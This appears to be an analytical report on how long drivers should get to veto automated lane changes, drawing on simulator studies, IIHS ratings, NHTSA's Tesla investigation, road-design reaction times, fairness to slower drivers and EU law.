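For a number such as age, the difference is the gap between two drivers as a fraction of the range in the record. For a category such as the type of task, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. Suppose the ages in the record span 60 years, and age, task and traffic have equal weights. A 45-year-old woman on a hands-free call in heavy traffic then differs from a 60-year-old on a call in light traffic by (0.25 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.42. She differs from a 30-year-old man on a call in heavy traffic by only 0.08, so he is the better match. If he had six seconds to take over and did so in 2.5, while she takes 3.4 and steers badly, the system stores 6 + (3.4 − 2.5) = 6.9 seconds for the next driver like her.

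Mostafavi and colleagues are still validating the method, and two of its steps would work poorly for vetoes. The second step favours drivers who took over quickly and smoothly, whereas a minimum should protect the slower ones among similar drivers. The third step depends on observing a response, but a driver who is happy to overtake doesn't give one, so if she refuses two lane changes a year, the system gets only two measurements. It could time how soon she looks in the mirror after each chime, but that leaves out the time she needs to decide.

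Other researchers have tested prediction models on take-overs. Mostafavi and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2021) used physiological signals and features of the situation to predict whether a take-over would be good or poor, and were correct about 70 per cent of the time. Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) also used data on the vehicle and on what the driver had been doing, and reached 93 per cent accuracy for take-over time and 83 per cent for quality. Such percentages usually count cases sorted into the right category, so they don't show how many seconds off a prediction was. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that such models often do worse with drivers or situations unlike those they were trained on.

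The worked example gives an idea of what that accuracy is worth. Say that the system allows five seconds if it predicts that a driver needs more than three, and three seconds otherwise. The table borrows the 70 and 93 per cent and assumes that the system is equally accurate for quick and slow drivers:

| Window | Drivers too late, out of 100 | Average window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s for everyone | 22 | 3.0 s |
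| 3 s or 5 s, 70% accurate | 8 | 3.8 s |
| 3 s or 5 s, 93% accurate | 3 | 3.5 s |
| 5 s for everyone | 2 | 5.0 s |

The less accurate system is barely better than a fixed window of 3.8 seconds, its average, which would be too short for about nine drivers. The more accurate system is much better than a fixed window of 3.5 seconds, which would be too short for 12. But if its accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent with new drivers, more than twice as many would miss the window. The manufacturer might not find out, because a driver who responds too late looks the same in the records as one who agreed.

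Mistaking a slow driver for a quick one is the more serious error, because she may lose her chance to reject the manoeuvre. The opposite error makes a quick driver wait two seconds longer than necessary. The system should therefore allow the longer time when the prediction is uncertain, and should only add time to a guaranteed minimum. A wrong prediction would then leave the driver no worse off than she would be with a fixed window of that minimum length.

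Even with an accurate adaptive system, the driver can't learn how long she has. She may get used to five seconds when she is on the phone. If the system fails to detect one of her calls, she gets three, and is still checking the mirror when the car begins to drift. A countdown on the instrument panel would show her the time left, but it would draw her eyes away from the mirror. Beeps that speed up might work better.

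One advantage of adapting the window to the traffic is that the system can directly measure the speed of the car behind. But when a fast car is approaching in the left lane, the driver has more to judge and the gap closes sooner. A longer window uses up the gap, while a shorter one gives her less time to reject the lane change when she is most likely to need to. It would be better to wait until that car has passed before announcing the lane change.

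### Approval and veto in a Japanese simulator

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, compared a veto directly with a request for permission. The Japan Automobile Research Institute published the experiment, in which 20 men and 20 women aged 22 to 69 used a Level 3 system in a simulator. The car drove itself along a straight two-lane motorway at 60 km/h, then slowed to 20 km/h behind a queue. In the right-hand lane, which is the overtaking lane in Japan, cars kept passing at 60 km/h. Each participant drove once with each of four designs, in varying order:

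- The first only followed the queue.
- The second advised the driver to take over and overtake by hand.
- The third offered to overtake, and did so if the driver pressed a button within six seconds.
- The fourth announced that it would overtake in six seconds, and did so unless the driver pressed the button.

Drivers could take over manually at any time. In all four designs, a display and a sound first alerted them to the slow traffic, and in the last three the message about overtaking came four seconds later. Drivers with a veto therefore had four seconds in which they could start looking around, then six seconds to refuse.

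| Design | Car overtook | Driver overtook by hand | Stayed behind the queue | Average time gap to the car in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the queue | – | 34 | 6 | 1.12 s |
| Advises overtaking | – | 37 | 3 | 0.83 s |
| Asks for approval | 36 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 s |
| Overtakes unless vetoed | 25 | 9 | 6 | 0.55 s |

Fifteen drivers vetoed the lane change, and nine of them then overtook by hand. Those nine evidently wanted to overtake, but not to have the car do it at a moment it had chosen. In the third design, where the car asked for confirmation, 36 drivers approved the manoeuvre. They included all 25 who let the car go ahead when it needed no approval, but the other 11 had vetoed it then. A veto doesn't always mean that the driver has seen a danger, so a manufacturer that counts vetoes can't treat each one as a mistake by its system.

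Muslim and colleagues conclude in their abstract that drivers trusted and accepted approval more than the veto, but their statistics support this only weakly. Although drivers rated approval slightly higher on every question, the difference in acceptance was not significant. For trust, the researchers report significant differences only between the veto and the two designs that couldn't change lanes by themselves.

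Drivers rated those two simpler designs significantly higher for acceptance than either approval or the veto. Muslim and colleagues attribute this to the designs sparing drivers a critical lane-change decision. That can't be the whole reason, since at least 34 of the 40 drivers decided to overtake by hand with each design. They may have minded the deadline more than the decision. Asked why they trusted the veto design less, drivers said that six seconds, twice the usual three, was very short with faster cars passing in the next lane.

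The drivers' complaint doesn't prove that they needed more time. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people who felt short of time did not reliably do worse. Muslim and colleagues also didn't include a dangerous lane change that drivers should have refused, and they report response times for lane changes, not for pressing the veto button. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of what drivers like than of how long they need.

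It does show one practical advantage of asking. Drivers left the automation on for longer when the car asked for approval, although manufacturers might expect the questions to discourage them. The average was 381 seconds with approval and 354 seconds with the veto, mainly because 12 of those who vetoed took over straight afterwards. Four participants also fell asleep at some point while the car was driving. Requiring approval would stop the car from changing lanes while the driver is asleep, which a veto system would allow.

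### When approval becomes a reflex

Asking for permission doesn't ensure that the driver checks the traffic. In the same experiment, 11 of the drivers who approved the manoeuvre (31 per cent) pressed the button without looking in the right-hand mirror. With the veto, six of the 25 who let the car overtake (24 per cent) hadn't looked either, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone who changed lanes by hand looked in the mirror for at least two seconds first.

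Each driver had used the approval design only once, after a short explanation. Nearly a third did not check the mirror on this first try, and more would probably skip it after a hundred uneventful approvals. However, traffic in the next lane was light, and people may take more care in a real car than in a simulator. The drivers still had some reason to look, because the car left average gaps of only about half a second when it changed lanes by itself.

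Even a driver who approves without looking has to notice the prompt and press a button, and if she is slow, she only spends longer behind the lorry. If the car has to change lanes to reach her exit, a slow response could make her miss it, but the system has the route and can prompt her a kilometre or two earlier. It also has to check the gap again when she approves, because the traffic may have changed since the prompt.

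Confirmation can also be quick. In the simulator study by Madigan and colleagues, drivers who used the indicator lever to tell the car to change lanes did so about as soon as those driving manually.

### Waiting for a look in the mirror

A gaze condition addresses the skipped mirror check. The UN rules already require a glance in the correct direction, although the manufacturer can decide how recent it must be. A stricter version would count only a look after the announcement. In the Japanese experiment, this would have kept the car from overtaking until the driver looked, for the six drivers who let it overtake without checking. If the approval button had also worked only after a look, the same would have applied to the 11 who approved without checking.

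This kind of window ends at different times for different drivers without anyone having to predict how long they need. For example, the car could require a two-second look at the mirror, as long as drivers took when they changed lanes by hand, and then allow another 1.5 seconds to object. If the driver turns to the mirror 1.5 seconds after the chime, the car may move after five seconds. If she is reading a message on the navigation screen and turns to the mirror only after four seconds, the car waits until 7.5. If she never looks, it cancels the manoeuvre. A fixed three-second window is too short for this, because a two-second look would leave only one second to notice, decide and press the button.

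The 1.5 seconds at the end matter because the driver may look over her shoulder out of worry about the motorcycle, and a car that took this as permission would pull out in front of it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) comes close to allowing that in its test protocol for Level 2 systems, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). The deliberate actions that can confirm a lane change under the protocol include turning the head to glance over the shoulder, using the indicator and pressing a button.

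The condition also depends on a camera that can tell where the driver is looking. None of the 14 systems that IIHS rated in March 2024 met all its requirements for driver monitoring, according to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). One car had no camera facing the driver. Glancing can also become a habit if drivers learn that it makes the car proceed. Still, a driver is less likely to miss a motorcycle while looking in a mirror for two seconds than while pressing a button.

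### The case for letting the car go first

In September 2025, the European Transport Safety Council submitted a paper titled "Can we give DCAS more authority without compromising safety?" The industry groups CLEPA and OICA commented on the draft 02 series that November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of UN documents.

A manufacturer can make a reasonable case for system-initiated manoeuvres. The car's sensors monitor the next lane continuously, while the driver can look in only one direction at a time. The gap may close while the car waits for her to confirm, and on a busy motorway it could request confirmation repeatedly without getting out from behind a slow lorry. If she approves every request without looking, the requests add work without making the manoeuvre safer. With a veto, she doesn't have to do anything when the lane change is fine, which is most of the time.

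The argument about reflexes is only half convincing. Confirmation can fail, but drivers also failed to check the mirror when they had a veto. The argument about gaps is stronger in dense traffic, but it weakens the case for the veto too, because a gap that closes while the driver is answering a question also closes during a veto window. To make full use of short gaps, the car would have to move almost at once, leaving the driver no real chance to object.

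The car's better view of the next lane is a good reason to let it cancel a lane change at any time, but a weaker reason to let it start one without asking the driver, who is there to catch what the sensors miss.

### Ratings and an investigation in the United States

IIHS gives a Level 2 car a "good" rating for lane changes if the driver has to start or confirm each one, or if the car doesn't make them at all. A car that can change lanes without the driver's input gets a "poor" rating. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* presents this as part of sharing control between driver and car.

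Of the first 14 systems, 12 received a good rating for lane changes. The two exceptions, General Motors' Super Cruise and a beta version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, relied on the driver to object. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* also lists both as poor for driver monitoring, so they were not among the best at checking that the driver was able to object.

IIHS checks with the owner's manual or the manufacturer whether the car can change lanes by itself. It doesn't time the warning, so a car that gives the driver ten seconds to veto a lane change would score no better than one that gives a single second. Taken literally, the rule also gives a poor rating to a car that asks for confirmation but lets the driver switch the question off. That seems right, because the drivers who find the question most annoying may well be those who have stopped checking the mirror. But the lane change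 rating doesn't decide the overall result. Super Cruise was rated "marginal" overall, ahead of ten systems with a good rating for lane changes.

Drivers seem to agree with IIHS. In its survey report, *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, drivers overwhelmingly preferred starting lane changes themselves to having the car start them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is looking at warning times more directly. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which Tesla classifies as a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involve cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In some, the car appeared to change into an oncoming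 lane "with little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene".

The investigation covers both the warning and the time to intervene. NHTSA wants to know whether such manoeuvres pre-empt the driver's supervision because she doesn't expect them. In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asks for:

- the time between the first alert and the violation, and the car's speed when the alert came;
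- a timeline of each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the car showed the driver and whether it judged her attentive;
- Tesla's own view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened;
- any studies of how drivers respond.

NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect also includes failing to give the driver "accurate, conspicuous, and timely" indications of what the car is about to do. Inadequate notice alone could therefore count against a manufacturer. NHTSA doesn't specify a minimum number of seconds.

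Tesla (2026) asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and NHTSA gave it until 23 February 2026 to provide some of the answers. In March, NHTSA stepped up a separate investigation into how the system performs in poor visibility. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car warns drivers properly when glare or dust affects its cameras.

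Tesla's answers could show how much warning drivers had on real roads and whether they were attentive. They will be less useful for working out how much warning drivers need. Most of the manoeuvres under investigation are ones the car should never have attempted, often unannounced, rather than lane changes a driver might reasonably accept. The records also over-represent cases where the driver was too late. NHTSA asked about attempted violations too, but a driver who easily prevented one had little reason to complain.

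## Whether one minimum time is fair to all drivers

If two drivers each have three seconds to refuse an automated lane change, and one needs 2.5 seconds while the other needs 3.2, only the first can refuse in time. A rule on the veto window can aim for equal time, meaning the same number of seconds for everyone, or for an equal chance, meaning that the same share of each group of drivers can refuse before the window closes.

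### The same window for two groups

Suppose drivers fall into two groups whose times to refuse follow the log-normal curve from the earlier worked example, with the same spread of 0.4. The quicker group has a median of 2.2 seconds, and the slower group's is 20 per cent longer, at 2.64 seconds.

The 20 per cent is an assumption, but laboratory studies of ageing find differences of about that size. The Federal Highway Administration describes one by Fozard and colleagues in which simple reactions slowed by 20 to 25 per cent between the ages of 20 and 80. Road experiments found much smaller differences, so the slower group could equally be drivers on the phone.

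| Veto window | Quicker group too late | Slower group too late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 22% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 4 s | 7% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 5 s | 2.0% | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| 6 s | 0.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 |

Fairness is better judged by the difference between the two groups' miss rates in percentage points than by their ratio, because the difference shows how many more drivers per 100 in the slower group are unable to refuse in time. Lengthening the window from three seconds to six lowers both miss rates and narrows the difference, but it raises the ratio. Judged by the ratio, six seconds would be less fair than three, even though 35 more of every 100 drivers in the slower group could refuse.

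A manufacturer could give both groups an equal chance by allowing the slower group 3.6 seconds and the quicker group three, so that 22 per cent of each would be too late. Cutting the quicker group's window to 2.5 seconds and keeping the slower group's at three would also be equal, but 37 per cent of each would be too late. A fair rule therefore also has to limit how many drivers miss the window. If the limit is 5 per cent, the quicker group needs 4.2 seconds and the slower group 5.1.

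A minimum time set for drivers as a whole can be too short for a larger share of slower drivers. Suppose 17 per cent of drivers belong to the slower group, like the older drivers in the earlier example. A window of 3.8 seconds would then be long enough for 90 per cent of all drivers, but 18 per cent of the slower group would still reject the manoeuvre too late.

### Reaction times in road design

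Road engineers also have to choose one reaction time for everybody who will use a road. To calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see in order to stop, American engineers allow 2.5 seconds before she brakes. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials set this value in its design manual and explained that the reaction time should be longer than average and long enough for nearly all drivers under most conditions (AASHTO, 1994).

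*Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* describes the research behind the 2.5-second figure. Johansson and Rumar timed 321 drivers who expected to brake. Their average reaction time was 0.66 seconds, but about 10 per cent took 1.5 seconds or longer. Surprise added about one second. Engineers added that second to the slower drivers' 1.5 seconds to get 2.5 seconds, nearly four times the average for drivers who expected to brake.

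The Federal Highway Administration's *Engineering and Technical Concepts* compares the design value with an average driver, who reacts in 1.1 seconds and brakes harder than the design assumes. At 60 mph, this driver needs about 98 metres to stop, while the design standard allows 174.

The standard may soon allow drivers less time to react. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, propose reducing it from 2.5 seconds to 2.2, based on recordings of crashes and near-crashes in ordinary driving. Drivers in those recordings took 1.3 seconds on average to react, and 90 per cent reacted within 2.2. *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design*, from the American highway research programme NCHRP, offers new criteria for future editions of the manual.

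The same team estimated that at 60 mph only about 3 per cent of the drivers in the recordings would have needed more than the current stopping distance. The distance covers so many people partly because it also allows for gentle braking, and few drivers both react slowly and brake gently. A veto window has no second margin like this, because a driver who reacts too late can't make up the lost time.

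The choice of percentile matters more in real traffic than on a test road. In the barrel experiment, 95 per cent of the drivers who braked did so within 2.2 seconds. In an earlier analysis of 159 naturalistic events, also listed by Savolainen and colleagues, the 85th percentile was 2.61 seconds and the 95th was 8.44 seconds. A regulator that wanted to cover 95 per cent of drivers could justify a short window or an impractically long one, depending on which study it used.

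Engineers allow more time where a driver has to work out what is going on. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019) adds time for detecting and recognising the situation. According to the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), the allowance before a stop is 3.0 seconds on rural roads and 9.1 on urban ones, and the resulting distance should suit 85 per cent of drivers in most challenging situations, "even for older drivers". Because of that last condition, a distance that suits 85 per cent of all drivers is not enough if it suits too few older ones.

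| What the value is for | Time allowed | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting before an emergency stop | 2.5 s | More than 90% of drivers |
| The same, as proposed in 2025 | 2.2 s | 90% of drivers in recorded crashes and near-crashes |
| Setting off from a stop sign | 2.0 s | About 85% of drivers tested |
| Deciding to stop in a complex situation | 3.0 s rural, 9.1 s urban | 85% of drivers, including older ones |

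Covering 85 per cent of drivers may be good enough at a stop sign, because a driver who needs longer than two seconds can wait. The driver behind the lorry can make the car wait only by rejecting the manoeuvre, which is a reason for the minimum warning time to cover a larger share of drivers.

If the invented medians are about right, 85 per cent of the quicker group could refuse within 3.3 seconds and 90 per cent within 3.7. The same shares of the slower group would need 4.0 and 4.4 seconds. Three seconds would therefore fall short of road engineers' usual standards for both groups.

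### Crossing times for slower pedestrians

Pedestrian signals offer another way to allow for slower people, since engineers can set a different time at each crossing. American engineers used to time signals for a walking speed of 4 feet (1.2 metres) per second. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Pedestrian Signal Safety for Older Persons* found that this speed suited most younger pedestrians but fewer than 85 per cent of older ones.

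Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), the current rules in California, uses 3.5 feet per second as the normal walking speed. Under these rules, engineers should consider 2.8 feet per second where older or disabled people routinely cross. On a road 18 metres wide, these speeds give pedestrians about 17 and 21 seconds to cross, compared with about 15 seconds at the older speed. Caltrans doesn't say what percentage of people either of the newer speeds accommodates.

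Some crossings also let pedestrians ask for more time by holding the button for two seconds, and others use sensors to track a person across and adjust the time to her speed. Neither method requires anyone to prove her age. But where crossings offer the long press, engineers may go back to setting the ordinary crossing time for a walking speed of 4 feet per second. A slow walker who doesn't know about the long press then gets less time than she would at a crossing without it. This is presumably why a sign next to the button must explain it.

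A car could offer a similar choice of veto windows. The driver would have to choose the longer one in advance, because holding a button for two seconds would use up most of a three-second window, and by then she might as well refuse. There is also the same risk that a manufacturer could cite the optional setting to justify a short default.

### Responsibility for a manoeuvre the driver didn't start

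Mütze's objection for the European Transport Safety Council is about more than the length of the warning. He argues that it is unfair to give drivers the extra and difficult task of supervising a machine and then hold them responsible for a manoeuvre they didn't make. Regulators accept a less capable system at Level 2 than at Level 3 because they expect the driver to catch what it misses. This makes the driver a supervisor, which Mütze thinks is the more accurate word. Driving lessons teach people to drive, not to supervise a machine, and people are bad at supervising for long periods.

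The veto is the best answer to this, because a driver who could easily have stopped a lane change bears some responsibility for letting it happen. She also chose to switch the system on. Drivers are already responsible for what their cruise control does, although a car that holds its speed is easier to predict than one that changes lanes.

But this answer works only for drivers who had time to refuse. In the two-group example, the car still changes lanes for 37 per cent of the slower drivers who object. They would be as responsible for a collision as a driver who saw the motorcycle and did nothing. So Mütze's argument is strongest for drivers who don't have time to refuse within a short window. It is weaker against driver-confirmed lane changes, where the driver has at least agreed to the manoeuvre.

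Mütze wants carmakers to prove that system-initiated manoeuvres are safe before regulators allow them. He quotes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which told his organisation that nobody knows which safeguards would ensure a driver is prepared to intervene. That supports putting the burden of proof on carmakers, but it doesn't rule out that some window could be long enough.

### Replies in defence of a single minimum

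A manufacturer could reply that three seconds is only a minimum, so cars may give drivers longer. Road designers often exceed their minimums. According to the Federal Highway Administration, many roads as built would suit a higher speed than the one engineers designed them for. Mattas and colleagues found one car that took longer over lane changes it started by itself, apparently to give the driver time to notice.

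However, the same team found that cars in the United States often left smaller gaps than the UN rules require, so manufacturers don't always keep to a margin when no rule requires it. A longer window also means more cancelled lane changes, which customers will notice, whereas they may never notice that a window was too short. The minimum time therefore has to be long enough to protect slower drivers even if manufacturers add nothing to it.

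A driver can also switch the system off, although a motorcyclist behind her cannot. Switching it off helps a driver who knows that she is too slow, but Lu and colleagues found that feeling short of time is not a reliable sign of being too slow. A driver who is slow only when she is on the phone has no reason to think of herself as a slow driver. If she has to switch off all the assistance to avoid announced lane changes, she also loses the steering support. Letting her choose driver-confirmed lane changes instead would be much better.

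A driving licence doesn't guarantee that someone can cope with a three-second warning, although a manufacturer could argue that it should, because licensing already sets a standard of fitness to drive. The experiments on age give this argument some support, since older drivers braked for the barrel and set off from junctions about as quickly as younger ones. In the junction experiment, however, the Federal Highway Administration noticed that many drivers tended to creep forward, look, and creep forward again. This let them split one hard decision into several easy ones and stop at any point. Someone can drive safely this way for decades and still struggle with a deadline that the car sets. A licence also doesn't show whether a driver is distracted on a particular day.

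Mütze has found no credible evidence that Level 2 systems improve safety once their side effects are included, and American crash and insurance data show little sign that they prevent collisions. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compares them to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. This weakens the most appealing argument against a strict rule, that it could take assistance away from the older drivers it is meant to protect, who may gain the most from it. Even so, a driver with a stiff neck might well benefit from sensors that cover her blind spot.

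Those results are for drivers in general and don't rule out a benefit for older ones. But older drivers could get most of the likely benefit without the car starting lane changes by itself. A blind-spot warning or a driver-confirmed lane change uses the same sensors, and new cars in the EU must already have emergency braking and emergency lane keeping.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Futurium's post, citing the consultancy Capgemini, wrongly places Level 2 and Level 3 systems under Annex III, point 3, of the EU AI Act. Annex III lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, and point 3 covers education and vocational training, such as software that marks exams. Point 2 mentions road traffic, but it concerns managing and operating critical infrastructure, which fits a traffic control centre better than a car changing lanes.

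For cars, the relevant rule is Article 6(1), under which an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I and that product needs an independent assessment. Section B of Annex I includes the EU's type-approval law for motor vehicles (Regulation 2018/858) and its General Safety Regulation (2019/2144). A lane change system could therefore count as high-risk.

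But under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply to products under Section B, plus Article 57 on regulatory test schemes in limited circumstances. So the Act's duties on risk management and human oversight don't bind the carmaker directly.

The high-risk requirements could still influence vehicle law, because Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components in vehicles. One of them, Article 14, requires that people overseeing a system be able to intervene or stop it, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Commission could cite this to support a minimum veto window. But Article 14 doesn't specify a number of seconds, so a driver could hardly use it to claim she was entitled to five.

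The post also gets the fines wrong. It gives a maximum of €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, which the Act reserves for prohibited practices. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent.

The post's question about elderly and distracted drivers doesn't depend on any of this. It comes under one of the seven principles for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group published as voluntary guidance in 2019. For now, the legal standard for the veto is "sufficient time", under Regulation No. 171, and UNECE doesn't specify what share of drivers it must be enough for.

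### Setting the time by age, health or behaviour

A manufacturer could give more time to everyone over 70, or to people with certain medical conditions. The Federal Highway Administration advises against a general correction for age in road design, because the effect of age depends so much on the task. An age threshold would also give a fit 71-year-old more time than a 69-year-old with arthritis, and it would not help a 30-year-old who is reading a message.

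Health is a more direct measure than age, but it is also more private. EU data protection law treats health data as a special category, which companies may use only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. Age isn't in that category, but a company still shouldn't collect more personal data than it needs. If drivers can choose the longer window without giving a reason, the company doesn't need a diagnosis or even a date of birth.

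An insurer that saw a driver had chosen a longer window might decide that she reacts slowly and raise her premium. A driver who feared this might keep the short window, so the setting should be stored only in the car.

Giving older drivers extra time is easier to defend than refusing them the feature, because extra time is a benefit. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on age or disability, but it is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. A regulator that wrote an age limit into the approval rules would therefore probably have more to justify than a carmaker that offered every driver a choice.

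Relying on observed behaviour avoids many of these problems. A car that waits until the driver has looked in the mirror needs to detect only where she is looking now, and it can delete the data afterwards. The General Safety Regulation already bars systems that warn drivers about distraction from keeping more data than they need or sharing it with third parties. The prediction method by Mostafavi and colleagues would be much harder to fit into such a rule because it depends on stored personal details.

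Measuring behaviour also disadvantages some drivers. If the car requires a look over the shoulder, a driver who can't turn her neck will never meet the condition. A camera may also track some people's eyes less well, for instance behind thick glasses. These drivers would keep their veto and would only be inconvenienced by staying behind the lorry, but the manufacturer should still accept another sign that they have checked, such as a look at a camera image of the blind spot.

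A driver blamed for a collision may need the car's records to show that she had too little time. GlobalAutoRegs lists a September 2025 paper by the European Transport Safety Council on event data recorders and data storage for Level 2 systems, and Futurium asks how a car can log every decision while protecting the driver's identity. The car could store only the times of the announcement, her glances and any button press, without video. Those times could show that the warning period ended before she had a fair chance to refuse, or that she spent it looking at her phone.
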